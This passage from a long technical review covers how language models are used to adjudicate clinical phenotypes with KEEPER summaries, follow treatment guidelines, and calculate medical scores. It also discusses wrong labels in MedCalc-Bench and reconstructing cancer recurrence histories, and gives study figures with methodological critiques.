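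- An 84-year-old had a heart attack code from a routine clinic visit and another 90 days later, with no hospital stay. The model attributed the second code to an old diagnosis carried forward.
- A third patient had no heart attack code, but went into cardiac arrest and received tenecteplase, a clot-dissolving drug used mainly for heart attacks. The model counted this as a heart attack.

Researchers select patients with a phenotype algorithm, which *CohortDiagnostics* defines as a computerised query that identifies a clinical event or condition in health data. The query may require only a heart attack code, or also a hospital stay, a treatment or the absence of an alternative diagnosis. Some of these algorithms perform badly. In *Identifying Pediatric Long COVID*, one flagged 156 of the 239 children whom reviewers judged to have the condition, but also 162 of the 412 whom they judged not to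 have it, so fewer than half of its flags were correct.

Researchers usually check an algorithm by reviewing a small sample of the patients it flagged. This gives the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity, because the missed cases are among the patients it didn't flag. Reviewing enough of those patients is expensive when a disease is rare. In *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues (2025) put the typical cost of manual review at $100 per patient. They tested whether GPT-4 could review patients using KEEPER's summaries.

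### How KEEPER prepares a case

KEEPER, the tool that arranges coded entries in the order of a clinical work-up, originally served human readers. OHDSI's current guide describes these steps:

1. The user writes a short clinical definition and lists the codes relevant to the disease and its rival diagnoses. For type 1 diabetes they include metformin, which mainly treats type 2.
2. A phenotype algorithm selects the patients and gives each an index date, or day 0, when the disease apparently began.
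3. The software extracts listed codes within fixed time windows. It looks for symptoms in the 30 days before day 0, laboratory tests within 30 days either side, and rival diagnoses within 90 days either side. Drugs and complications can come from any time. It also includes every diagnosis recorded on day 0, whether listed or not.
4. The software turns the result into text, and a person or a language model decides whether the patient had the disease.

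Experts originally chose the codes. In the current version, a language model can draft the lists for a person to review. The draft in the guide's diabetes example has 481 entries.

One of the diseases Schuemie and colleagues tested was osteoporosis, a loss of bone density that makes fractures more likely. Their phenotype algorithm accepts the first osteoporosis diagnosis in a patient's record, which can be any of 223 ICD-10 codes. KEEPER then searches for evidence such as earlier fractures, recent pain around the pelvis, cancer, and later treatment with zoledronic acid, a drug that slows bone loss.

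These three invented patients all have the code M81.0, for osteoporosis after menopause, on day 0.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier fracture | Wrist, day −200 | None | None |
| Bone density scan | Day −10 | None | Day 0 |
| Rival diagnosis | None | Cancer spread to bone, day −20 | None |
| Later treatment | Zoledronic acid, day 14 | Zoledronic acid, day 14 | None |

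Patients A, B and C all have a diagnosis code for osteoporosis, so a model that relies on the code will accept all three diagnoses. Patient A has a fracture, a scan and a drug treatment that all fit osteoporosis. Patient B received the same drug, but doctors also give it for cancer in the bones, so it is only weak evidence of osteoporosis. For patient C, the clinic may have entered the code only as the reason for a scan.

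### The prompt experiment

GPT-4 initially made this mistake. Schuemie and colleagues developed their prompt on difficult cases across six diseases, choosing patients with some but not all of the expected evidence. A single reviewer had set the correct answers. Each row below adds an instruction to the prompt in the row above.

| Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
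| Answer yes or no | 98.5% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Discuss the evidence for and against | 98.0% | 7.3% | 53% |
| Write a clinical narrative that fits the data | 97.5% | 19.4% | 58% |
| Remember that a diagnosis code alone is not enough | 81.9% | 83.1% | 82% |
| Follow set instructions for uncertain cases | 86.8% | 83.9% | 85% |
| Learn from two solved examples | 82.8% | 73.4% | 78% |

When asked the question without further instructions, GPT-4 confirmed the diagnosis for nearly every patient. Phenotype algorithms had already flagged these patients, usually because of a diagnosis code, so GPT-4's answers added almost nothing to what the researchers knew. Asking it to discuss the evidence barely helped.

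One reminder about how to interpret the data made the largest difference. The paper reports 358 patients, but its percentages fit 204 true cases and 124 non-cases, or 328 in total. On those counts, the reminder led GPT-4 to reject 79 more non-cases but also 32 more true cases. The instructions on uncertainty led it to accept ten of those 32. Before those instructions, GPT-4 had sometimes answered yes when another diagnosis was more likely, and sometimes no when there was little reason for doubt.

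The two solved examples made both measures worse. The researchers tried few-shot prompting only once, so other examples might have helped. They chose the fifth prompt, which is zero-shot, although they used labelled patients to guide every revision.

The prompt had been tuned on GPT-4, and other models did worse with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a specificity of 58.9%. Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, still confirmed the diagnosis for nearly everyone, with a specificity of 12.9%. A modified version called Sheep-Duck-Llama-2 reached 62.1%.

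### Comparison with human reviewers

The researchers then fixed the prompt and tested it on three other sets, part of a project that required 1,828 human reviews.

| Test set | Reference standard | GPT-4 compared with individual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hospital patients, four diseases | Two reviewers with the full charts, who discussed each case until they agreed | Similar sensitivity and specificity |
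| 80 insurance patients, same four diseases | Majority vote of clinicians reading KEEPER summaries | Higher sensitivity; specificity near the bottom of the human range |
| 150 insurance patients, the six diseases used to develop the prompt | Majority vote of clinicians reading KEEPER summaries | Almost perfect specificity; sensitivity near the bottom of the human range |

Only the first set tests whether GPT-4 was right about the patient. In the other two, the human reviewers saw the same summaries as GPT-4, so both could give the same wrong answer if a summary omitted a decisive fact. The first set is small, but it suggests that a summary can contain enough evidence. In the original KEEPER experiment, Ostropolets and colleagues found that clinicians matched the reference standard about as often with summaries (88.1% of patients) as with full charts.

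Both people and models had trouble with acute bronchitis and viral hepatitis A in the third set. A hepatitis diagnosis depends on blood results, but only about 30% of the laboratory tests in the insurance data had a result. The record might show that a doctor ordered a panel of hepatitis tests without showing which, if any, was positive, so a stronger model would have the same problem.

### What 25,000 verdicts showed about one algorithm

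In February 2024, Schuemie and colleagues used GPT-4 to measure the accuracy of OHDSI's phenotype algorithm for rheumatoid arthritis. To find cases that the algorithm might miss, they gathered everyone with any relevant diagnosis, symptom, treatment, complication or laboratory test, and drew a random sample of 25,000. Reviewing the sample with GPT-4 took 92 hours and cost about $900, whereas human review, at $100 per patient, would have cost $2.5 million.

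GPT-4 classified 360 patients (1.4%) as having the disease. Compared with those classifications, the phenotype algorithm had a sensitivity of 93.0% and a positive predictive value of 56.5%. These figures imply that the algorithm flagged about 593 people, of whom 335 had the disease according to GPT-4 and 258 did not, and that it missed the other 25 of the 360. If GPT-4's classifications are correct, more than two in five patients in a study that used this algorithm would not have the disease. Researchers could choose a stricter algorithm or adjust their results for the error.

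### How the model's mistakes would bias the result

Those estimates treat GPT-4's verdicts as correct. The published confidence intervals (52.4% to 60.5% for the predictive value and 89.9% to 95.5% for sensitivity) account for sampling error but not for wrong verdicts. The next table shows how 50 mistakes of different kinds would change the estimates.

| GPT-4's mistakes | True predictive value | True sensitivity |
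|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 93% |
| 50 of the 335 flagged patients it accepted do not have the disease | 48% | 92% |
| 50 of the 258 flagged patients it rejected do have it | 65% | 94% |
| 50 of the 24,382 unflagged patients it rejected do have it | 56% | 82% |

The sensitivity estimate is more fragile, because being wrong about one in every 490 patients in the last group would lower it by 11 points.

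GPT-4's specificity in the prompt experiment can't be used to estimate its error rate here. With a specificity of 83.9%, it would have wrongly accepted about 4,000 of the 25,000 people, but it accepted only 360 in total. Most of the 25,000 were probably easy to reject, since people needed only one relevant symptom to be included. Even so, if GPT-4 wrongly accepted 0.5% of the patients without the disease, about a third of its 360 cases would be false positives.

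Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues simulated the effect of such errors on 10,000 cases (*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, 2025). When 10% of patients have a disease, a labeller with 90% specificity adds 900 false cases to the 1,000 real ones. A perfect diagnostic system tested against those labels would appear to find only 53% of cases. (The abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95%, but the paper's formula gives 69% at that specificity.) The simulations assume that the labeller and the system make mistakes independently, which usually makes the system look worse than it is.

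KEEPER and the algorithm use the same coded data, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If a clinic repeatedly enters an arthritis code for someone with ordinary joint pain and prescribes a drug that treats both, the algorithm may flag the patient and GPT-4 may accept the case, which makes the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If nobody coded a patient's arthritis, both would probably miss it, and the algorithm's "no" would be counted as correct.

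Human review of a random sample could measure these errors. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes reviewing every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest. If reviewers sample *m* of *N* unflagged patients, each missed case they find represents *N*/*m* cases. If they find *a* true cases among the flagged patients and *c* in the sample, the estimated sensitivity is *a* / (*a* + *c* × *N*/*m*).

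For the arthritis algorithm, each missed case found in a sample of 500 unflagged patients would count as about 49. The estimated sensitivity would be 100% if the sample contained no missed cases, 87% if it contained one and 77% if it contained two. This imprecision is the main argument for having a model review thousands of records. Tang and colleagues suggest adding a second stage that samples more heavily from patients with a higher predicted risk. In their simulations, this helped when missed cases were concentrated in certain risk groups, but not when the risk scores were uninformative.

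### KEEPER in 2026

KEEPER no longer depends on GPT-4. OHDSI's guide to using it with language models recommends o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, and lists a cost of $60 to $80 for reviewing 10,000 patients. The same review would have cost about $360 at the 2024 price. Shoaibi (2026), in *Phenotype Aphril*, reports that prompts for newer models no longer need an instruction to reason step by step, and that the software now requires answers in a fixed format.

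The model also states whether its certainty is high or low. The guide's example evaluates a simple phenotype algorithm for type 1 diabetes.

| Model's certainty | Flagged and accepted | Flagged but rejected | Accepted but not flagged | Neither | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 924 | 241 | 12 | 8,371 | 98.7% |
| Low | 92 | 16 | 51 | 43 | 64.3% |
| All | 1,016 | 257 | 63 | 8,414 | 94.2% |

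Only 202 of the model's 9,750 verdicts were uncertain, but they included 51 of the 63 cases the algorithm apparently missed. If all 51 were mistakes by the model, the algorithm's true sensitivity would be nearly 99%. At the speed clinicians reached in the original KEEPER study, one person could review the 202 summaries in about five hours. This review would not catch mistakes the model made with high certainty.

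The algorithm's positive predictive value in this example was about 80%. In another example in the same guide, the model accepted only 2 of 20 patients flagged by the same algorithm. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the two examples probably use different databases. If so, researchers would need to recheck an algorithm in each database they use.

Shoaibi applied the method to eight definitions of a heart attack, using a model's classifications of 10,000 patients as the reference standard, and calls the approach "non-circular", which is only partly true. The model uses much more than the diagnosis code, but two of the definitions also require a diagnostic test or treatment and the absence of a competing diagnosis. Because the model uses the same evidence, it would tend to agree with those two definitions even when they are wrong.

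The heart attack cases also show how much the exact question matters. In one of Ryan's examples, a patient had three codes for an old heart attack and none for a new one. The model answered yes with high certainty, but noted that the event predated the available records. That is correct if the question is whether the patient has ever had a heart attack, but a study of new heart attacks after starting a drug would have to exclude the case. Shoaibi lists confusion between old and new heart attacks among the main sources of error, along with missing troponin results.

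### Detecting many diseases without labelled training data

KEEPER needs a separate set of code lists for each disease. Neves, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot learning for clinical phenotyping*, instead converted each patient's coded record into a dated summary and asked models about 20 chronic conditions. They tested the models on the records of 1,000 patients at a Lisbon hospital. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.65 for rules that combined diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results, and 0.51 for diagnosis codes alone. Diagnosis codes were usually right when present, but they identified only 36% of the cases.

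The comparison is probably biased towards GPT-4o. A physician reviewed only the 3,227 verdicts on which the methods disagreed and 100 on which they agreed, and used the models' explanations during the review. The rules were also probably faulty or incomplete for two conditions. They found no patients with an irregular heartbeat or an enlarged prostate, while GPT-4o identified these in 5.0% and 8.2% of patients, respectively.

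Pan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models with Human Expertise for Disease Detection*, built a label-free pipeline that reads notes instead of codes. They applied it to 551,095 notes of 64 types from 3,088 heart patients admitted to hospital in Alberta, Canada, in 2015. The model was Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, a version of the small 2023 model Mistral 7B.

The pipeline first gave the model up to 200 notes of each type and discarded the types that rarely mentioned the disease. It then kept only sentences containing keywords that a clinician had chosen. For each remaining document, the model used one prompt to determine whether the patient had the disease and another to extract laboratory values or blood pressures, which ordinary code compared with a threshold. The software then combined the answers into one conclusion per patient.

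| | Patients with the disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 27.7% | 91.0% | 85.5% | 70.5% |
| Heart attack | 55.4% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 76.5% |
| Hypertension | 65.9% | 94.3% | 32.6% | 72.2% |

The predictive values for hypertension and diabetes are similar only because hypertension was more common. Labelling every patient as having hypertension would have been right 65.9% of the time, so the pipeline's 72.2% is a small improvement. For diabetes, labelling every patient as a case would have been right 27.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the pipeline.

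Hypertension is harder to judge from separate notes because a diagnosis normally requires repeated high readings, and pain or stress can raise blood pressure temporarily. Many drugs for high blood pressure also treat other heart conditions, which all these patients probably had. The model also made simpler mistakes. It sometimes treated a normal reading such as 112/78 as high, and it mistook a thyroid drug for a diabetes treatment.

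Extracting numbers for the code to check added almost nothing. On its own, this method found 0.1% of heart attacks and 1.5% of diabetes cases, probably because the notes rarely repeat laboratory results. The hospital's laboratory tables would have been a better source.

Some of the false positives may have been real cases. The reference standard combined a heart registry with diagnosis codes. Pan and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the false positives to diagnoses written in the notes but missing from that standard. If that share applies to hypertension, correcting these errors would raise specificity only from 33% to about 39%. Another 40% to 50% of the false positives were suspected cases, such as patients with a very high reading and a blood pressure drug but no recorded diagnosis. Whether those count as errors depends on how much evidence the researchers require.

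## Treatment guidelines, medical scores and table queries: running the rule in code

The rules in the earlier tests determined things such as whether a patient has a disease or whether an infection counts. A treatment guideline instead uses a series of branching questions to recommend a treatment. For example, the stage of a cancer determines the next question, and the answers together determine the drug. A medical score adds up points for a few facts about the patient. Much of this is logic and arithmetic, which ordinary code does exactly, so researchers have tested how much of the rule to leave to the language model.

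### Guideline adherence since 2024

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the records of 2,400 real patients who had come to an emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or an inflamed gallbladder. The test imitates a doctor's work-up. A model receives examination findings, laboratory results and scan reports only if it requests them, according to *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026), which reuses the cases. *CliCARE* (Li, Liang and colleagues) cites the 2024 study as evidence that even the best models of the time did poorly at following treatment guidelines and interpreting laboratory results.

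Newer models do better. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (November 2026) reported how often drug orders for 355 hospital patients followed the guidelines. It compared the Decision2Care system with three general models running in the same agent software and with the care doctors documented.

| | All patients | Gallbladder: antibiotics | Gallbladder: intravenous fluids | Diverticulitis: painkillers |
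|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 88.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 98.1% | 71.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6% | 94.6% | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5 | 58.7% | 91.8% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Documented care | 81.4% | 93.3% | 97.8% | 36.7% |

Overall, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the guidelines about as often as the doctors did, and the small difference could be due to chance. All three general models did well on antibiotics for gallbladder patients and fell short mostly on fluids. Neither the models nor the doctors did well on painkillers for diverticulitis, so that guideline may be stricter than ordinary practice.

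### Checklists and treatment paths

Turning a guideline into a checklist is one way to keep a model close to it. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* (Schubert, Soyka and colleagues, 2025) does this with GPT-4. The model finds the diagnosis in a medical report and suggests a guideline, but a doctor makes the final choice and ordinary software fetches the text. The model then converts the text into a checklist if necessary and judges the report against each item, and a doctor checks the result.

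On 17 simulated reports about headaches, GPT-4 judged 67 of 77 checklist items correctly (87%). On physician-written reports about four other neurological conditions, it judged 24 of 31 correctly (77.4%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctor had to choose the guideline, because GPT-4 suggested a real guideline for only 12 of the 17 simulated reports.

Li, Liang and colleagues built CliCARE, which looks for the path through a treatment guideline that best matches a cancer patient's history. It turns the record into a series of dated events and lists every path through the guideline as a series of steps. It scores each path by matching every step to the event with the most similar embedding, then adding up the similarities. A language model re-ranks the highest-scoring paths, and a model uses the matched path to help write a summary and a recommendation.

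With CliCARE, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recommendations for patients at a Chinese cancer hospital scored 4.97 out of 5, compared with 2.82 with standard retrieval. On US hospital records, CliCARE barely beat another retrieval system, 4.33 to 4.32. Three language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, assigned these scores. Their ratings correlated at about 0.7 with those of three oncologists.

The path score measures resemblance and does not test whether the patient meets the guideline's conditions. It ignores the order of events, and a longer path can score higher because it has more steps. The re-ranking may correct some of these errors, but a language model still makes the final decision.

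### MedDEx: the model reads and the code decides

In October 2026, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, described MedDEx, which gives the decision to program code. MedDEx stores each guideline in three parts. *P* is a list of conditions, such as whether a surgeon has removed the tumour. *F* is a set of rules for values that need calculating, such as the stage of a cancer. *G* is a graph whose branches test the conditions and lead to treatments. The system processes a patient's record, *x*, in four steps:

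1. (*ŝ*, *e*) = *M*(READ, *x*, *P*). The language model *M* reads the record and gives each condition a value from a fixed list (*ŝ*). It also extracts raw evidence (*e*), such as the tumour's size.
2. *s* = *ŝ* ∪ *F*(*e*). Code calculates the remaining values from the evidence and adds them to the list, which gives the complete patient state, *s*.
3. *O* = *R*(*s*). The rule executor, *R*, follows the graph from its first branch to an end point. *O* is the set of decisions that the guideline allows there.
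4. *y* = *M*(WRITE, *x*, *s*, *G*<sub>*O*</sub>). The model writes the plan, *y*, from the record, the patient state and the part of the guideline that covers those decisions.

In one of the paper's cases, a surgeon had removed a 1.8 cm lung tumour. One of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer, and the tumour had an EGFR gene mutation that certain drugs target. Doctors stage lung cancer using three categories: T for the size and local extent of the tumour, N for the lymph nodes, and M for distant spread. The model extracted the facts, and the code calculated the stage as T1b N1 M0. The code then checked for distant spread, found none, checked whether surgery was complete, and selected the guideline for treatment after surgery. The model's plan, at least three years of the drug osimertinib, matched the treating doctor's.

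### Results on three benchmarks

Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx on three sets of cases without fine-tuning any model. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model released in 2025. Its LungCURE results are for the cases in English.

| Benchmark | Cases | Correct answer comes from | One model call | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP | 7,458 cases with 440 guidelines | The guideline | 83.2% | 96.3% |
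| MedGUIDE | 7,747 multiple-choice questions on 53 decision trees | The decision tree | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| LungCURE: exact stage | 1,000 lung cancer records | The reference stage | 3.4% | 31.9% |
| LungCURE: agreement with the treatment plan | The same records | The treating doctor | 49.6% | 55.8% |

Lu and colleagues describe only the LungCURE cases as real patient records. MedGUIDE's questions contain short patient descriptions, and each MEGA-CDP case pairs a record with the guideline that applies to it.

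The large gain on MEGA-CDP needs careful interpretation because the code comes from the same decision trees that determine the correct answers, so correct facts should always lead to the correct conclusion. The comparison is fair because every method received the same guideline, but the test does not cover turning a guideline's prose into a decision tree. On MedGUIDE, the code often left several options open, so the model still had to choose among them.

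On the Chinese version of the LungCURE cases, MedDEx raised staging accuracy from 2.3% to 30.3%, but agreement with the doctors' plans hardly changed (53.4% with one call and 53.9% with MedDEx).

MedDEx needed far fewer model calls and much less time than systems in which several copies of a model discuss a case. On MEGA-CDP it averaged 2.3 calls and 15 seconds per case, while MedAgents, a system of simulated specialists, averaged 20.5 calls and 211 seconds. MedAgents' conclusions agreed with the guideline 77.2% of the time, less often than those from a single call.

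All of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B), so they are weak evidence of how much a leading model of late 2026 would gain from having code make the decision. The gain would probably be smaller. In the urinary infection study, GPT-4o seemed to apply the definition about as well as code did when both had the same list of symptoms.

### Good rules cannot repair wrong facts

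The staging code follows the published rules for lung cancer, but the system got the exact stage right less than a third of the time. Most of these errors probably came from mistakes in the evidence the model extracted. With Qwen2.5-7B on the English records, the T category was right for 52% of patients, N for 71% and M for 67%. All three were right for 27%, close to the 25% expected if the errors were independent.

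Lu and colleagues also gave the rule executor progressively worse information without changing the executor itself. They measured how often its treatment scenario, such as treatment after surgery, matched the doctor's. They used a keyword program to infer the doctor's scenario from the written plan.

| Information given to the same rules | Correct scenario |
|---|---|
| Full MedDEx | 67.0% |
| The model works out the stage instead of code | 65.3% |
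| No separate model call for staging | 54.5% |
| A free-text patient profile instead of fixed values | 24.7% |

The lung cancer patient shows why some errors matter more than others. If the model had missed her operation, the code would have classified the tumour as operable and selected a guideline for patients who still need surgery. If it had missed the cancerous lymph node, the stage would have been wrong but the scenario would have stayed the same, because the code checks for completed surgery before it looks at the lymph nodes. This helps explain why removing the staging code lowered staging accuracy by 18.8 points but agreement with the doctors' plans by only 1.3 points.

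The researchers then tested whether better prompts could replace the code. Given each patient's facts and correct stage, the model chose the right scenario for 38.3% of patients when the prompt listed only the scenarios' names, and for 59.5% when it included the guideline's entry rules word for word. Chain-of-thought prompting (asking for step-by-step reasoning) did not improve on that, and adding nine worked examples lowered the result to 35.4%. The code chose correctly for 79.9% of patients from the same information.

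Nearly all of that gap came from patients whose cancer had spread. For them, the best prompt reached 52.1% and the code 86.8%, compared with 69.4% and 73.5% for the other patients. The rules for cancer that has spread combine more conditions because they also depend on mutations, earlier treatment and the number of tumours. When the model was wrong, it usually chose a closely related scenario. With broader groups of scenarios, step-by-step reasoning and code were both right 94.2% of the time.

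### Counting rows in a table

Many clinical rules also require counting or filtering rows in a table, for instance to find every high creatinine result within a week. Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, tested nine models on small tables drawn from 50,000 emergency visits to New York's Mount Sinai hospitals in 2024. The tables had 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns, with 50 tables for each of 25 combinations of row and column counts.

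The models had to count the table rows that met one condition and, in a second task, the rows that met several conditions including an exclusion. An invented example of the second task is counting patients over 65 who arrived by ambulance but were not admitted. For this task, the researchers also asked each model to write a short Python program, which they ran on the table.

| Model | One condition, direct answer | Several conditions, direct answer | Several conditions, generated code |
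|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 49.4% | Nearly perfect |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.0% | 35.2% | Nearly perfect |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 21.9% | Nearly perfect |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.4% | 46.1% | 98% of replies in an unusable format |

The small Qwen model evidently understood the question, since its programs gave the right answers, but it could not reliably apply the conditions to the rows by itself. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the harder task to 77.4%. With this kind of prompt, however, its accuracy fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on the largest, whereas a program does not become less accurate when a table has more rows.

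Generated code failed mostly because of formatting or syntax errors. The researchers required each program to be returned in a particular data format, and three models derived from DeepSeek's R1 made these errors in 34% to 50% of their replies. Accepting the code in another form might have made some of those replies usable.

The code test used only 50 questions per model, and the models tested, including GPT-4o, date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may count better without code, but there is little reason to make them do so when they can write a program that someone can check and run again.

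### Calculating a medical score

Calculating a medical score can be divided into reading the record and doing the arithmetic. The LACE score, for example, estimates the risk that a patient will die or have an unplanned readmission soon after discharge. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 72-year-old man with heart failure.

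| Fact needed | In the record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 4 days | 4 |
| Type of admission | Emergency | 3 |
| Charlson index (a measure of other illnesses) | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency visits in the past six months | 2 | 2 |
| **LACE score** | | **11** |

Ye and colleagues write the calculation as *y* = *g*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*m*</sub>), where each *x* is a fact from the record and *g* is the fixed rule that converts the facts into points and adds them up. A person or a model has to find the facts, and code can then apply *g*.

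Models that both find the measurements and apply the rules themselves make errors in each step. In *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) gave several open models the written rules for SOFA, one worked example and a day of measurements from intensive care. SOFA rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the ratings. The best model without fine-tuning, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the right total for 44% of patients. It often failed to pick out the right measurements. For example, its total for the day's urine output was right only 28% of the time.

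Qwen3.6-27B also made mistakes after that point. Its final score was consistent with its own six organ ratings only 80% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be formatting errors, because a program read the answers. The privacy rules for the data kept Staniek and colleagues from testing the larger commercial models.

### The wrong answers in MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench is the most widely used public test of medical calculation. It covers 55 calculators and has 11,100 questions, 1,047 of them reserved for testing. The patient notes come from published case reports. Its developers used GPT-3.5 to match patients with calculators and GPT-4 to extract the facts, and wrote Python scripts to calculate the reference answers. A model's numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer.

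This is the same division of work as in MedDEx, and Ye and colleagues found that it had produced many wrong reference answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each test answer five times, with access to the extracted facts and a web search. It flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers (26.6%) as wrong in at least four of the five checks, and these answers involved 40 of the 55 calculators. A doctor reviewed seven of the flagged answers and agreed that all seven were wrong.

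Three of the errors show different ways for a calculation in code to fail:

- **A wrong fact.** One question asked for the anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The note gave no albumin result, but GPT-4 took the haemoglobin value of 17.1 g/dL for albumin. The script calculated 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, then added 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) and returned −2.75. An albumin of 17.1 is physically impossible, so a simple range check would have caught the mistake.
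- **A wrong program.** The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness, counted one component twice.
- **The wrong rule.** A formula that corrects sodium for high blood sugar gave an answer for a woman whose blood sugar was dangerously low. The arithmetic was right, but the formula did not apply to her.

In a separate check, Gemini calculated each score five times without seeing the original answer. On 887 questions, at least four runs agreed, or three agreed and another came close. For 286 of these, Gemini's answer differed from the original by more than 5%, or Gemini answered that the score could not be calculated. Three doctors then worked through 50 of the questions with the largest disagreements, one doctor per question. Their answers agreed with Gemini's on 37 questions and with the original answers on 10. Because these were the most disputed questions, the original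 answers were much more reliable overall than 10 out of 50 suggests.

In February 2026, four leading models, all with web search and code, scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions with the original labels, and the same answers scored 16 to 23 points higher with the corrected labels. The higher scores may be somewhat too high. Gemini produced most of the corrected labels, so a model that misread a rule the same way Gemini did would get credit for it. The 887 questions also leave out 160 on which Gemini's own runs disagreed too much.

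Wrong labels also affect training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, changing only which answers earned a reward. On the 50 questions the doctors had answered, the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%.

The benchmark's developers have since released revised versions, which makes published scores hard to compare. Ye and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on version 1.2, but version 1.2 corrected labels and also replaced most of the questions.

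### What it costs to put a rule in code

Writing the code used to be the main obstacle. The respiratory failure rules, for example, took 18 months to develop. Language models can now draft much of the code. For MedDEx, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rule code, and Lu and colleagues checked it against the guidelines, tested it on examples and revised it. They caution that these checks were not an independent clinical validation.

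That checking matters because an error in code affects every patient to whom the faulty line applies. The double-counting in the coma score, for example, went into a widely used benchmark. But one correction fixes such an error everywhere, whereas rewording a prompt may fix some cases and break others. MedDEx also records the facts, the stage and the chosen scenario for each patient, which helps to trace a wrong answer.

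Rules also change, and different places may use different versions. Doctors convert opioid doses into an equivalent amount of morphine to judge their risk. Under older CDC guidance, 70 mg of methadone a day counted as 840 mg of morphine, because the multiplier for doses above 60 mg was 12. The current multiplier is 4.7, which gives 329 mg, but some US states' guidance still reflects the old figure. Code can apply either multiplier correctly, so a hospital has to choose one and keep track of changes. It also has to do this if a model reads the rule from a prompt, although changing a sentence is easier than changing and retesting a program.

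The programmer must also decide what happens when a fact is missing. MedDEx's last lung cancer rule assigns every remaining patient without distant spread to the "resectable" scenario. A rule like this always gives an answer, even if the model missed information that would have changed it. Lu and colleagues let the model mark some facts as unknown, but they did not test a version that refuses to decide when important information is missing. Such a version would probably be useful, because 66 of the 887 questions had no valid answer when the MedCalc-Bench labels were recalculated.

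Many guidelines also contain conditions that code cannot check. A program can test whether creatinine is above 2.0, but whether a patient is fit enough for chemotherapy is partly a matter of judgement. In MedDEx, the model still decides whether such conditions hold, and it chooses between treatments when the guideline allows several. Staniek and colleagues point out that doctors at a particular hospital may want exceptions for patients with certain chronic diseases, and that nobody may have written these down. They propose training a model on doctors' corrections, though they tested this only with simulated corrections. Hospitals can add exceptions to the code once they have agreed on them.

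Leaving the judgement to a model is also risky. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* describes a test of ChatGPT-4o on 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer. Experts found substantial agreement between its advice and that of the hospital's cancer team, but it sometimes recommended a different order of treatments or different chemotherapy, and it invented some information. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, reviewers read 20 charts for which a model had given guideline-based advice on breathing support. They found mistakes or omissions in the model's explanations for 30% of the charts, and clinically significant ones for 15%.

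That study also points out that guidelines may not suit patients with several illnesses. One guideline may recommend a drug that another advises against, so running both correctly in code would produce conflicting recommendations. Someone would still have to decide which illness matters more for that patient.

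## Reconstructing long cancer histories

Applying a treatment guideline correctly requires knowing the cancer's stage, whether it has come back and which drugs the patient has had. After several years of treatment, these facts may be spread over thousands of pages of records, and finding them can be harder than applying the guideline.

### Why a recurrence is easy to miss

Most metastatic breast cancers (those that have spread to distant organs) are recurrences of an earlier cancer, according to *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records* (Dickerson, McClure and colleagues, 2026). But the US registry programme SEER covers metastatic disease only if the cancer had already spread at diagnosis, as it has in 6% of new cases. Estimates of how many Americans have metastatic breast cancer therefore rely on simulations and insurance claims.

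Registries that do track recurrences can miss many of them. Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *RadOnc-GPT*, cite an audit of a head and neck cancer registry that had recorded only 61% of recurrences. The missed recurrences tended to come later, after a median of 1,007 days, compared with 414 days for the recorded ones.

Sometimes no single document states that the cancer has recurred. After radiotherapy for prostate cancer, one definition of recurrence is a rise in the blood protein PSA to 2 ng/mL above its lowest value. If a man's PSA falls to 0.4 and later results are 1.2, 1.9 and 2.5, the last one meets the definition, but a reader can see this only by comparing it with the lowest result.

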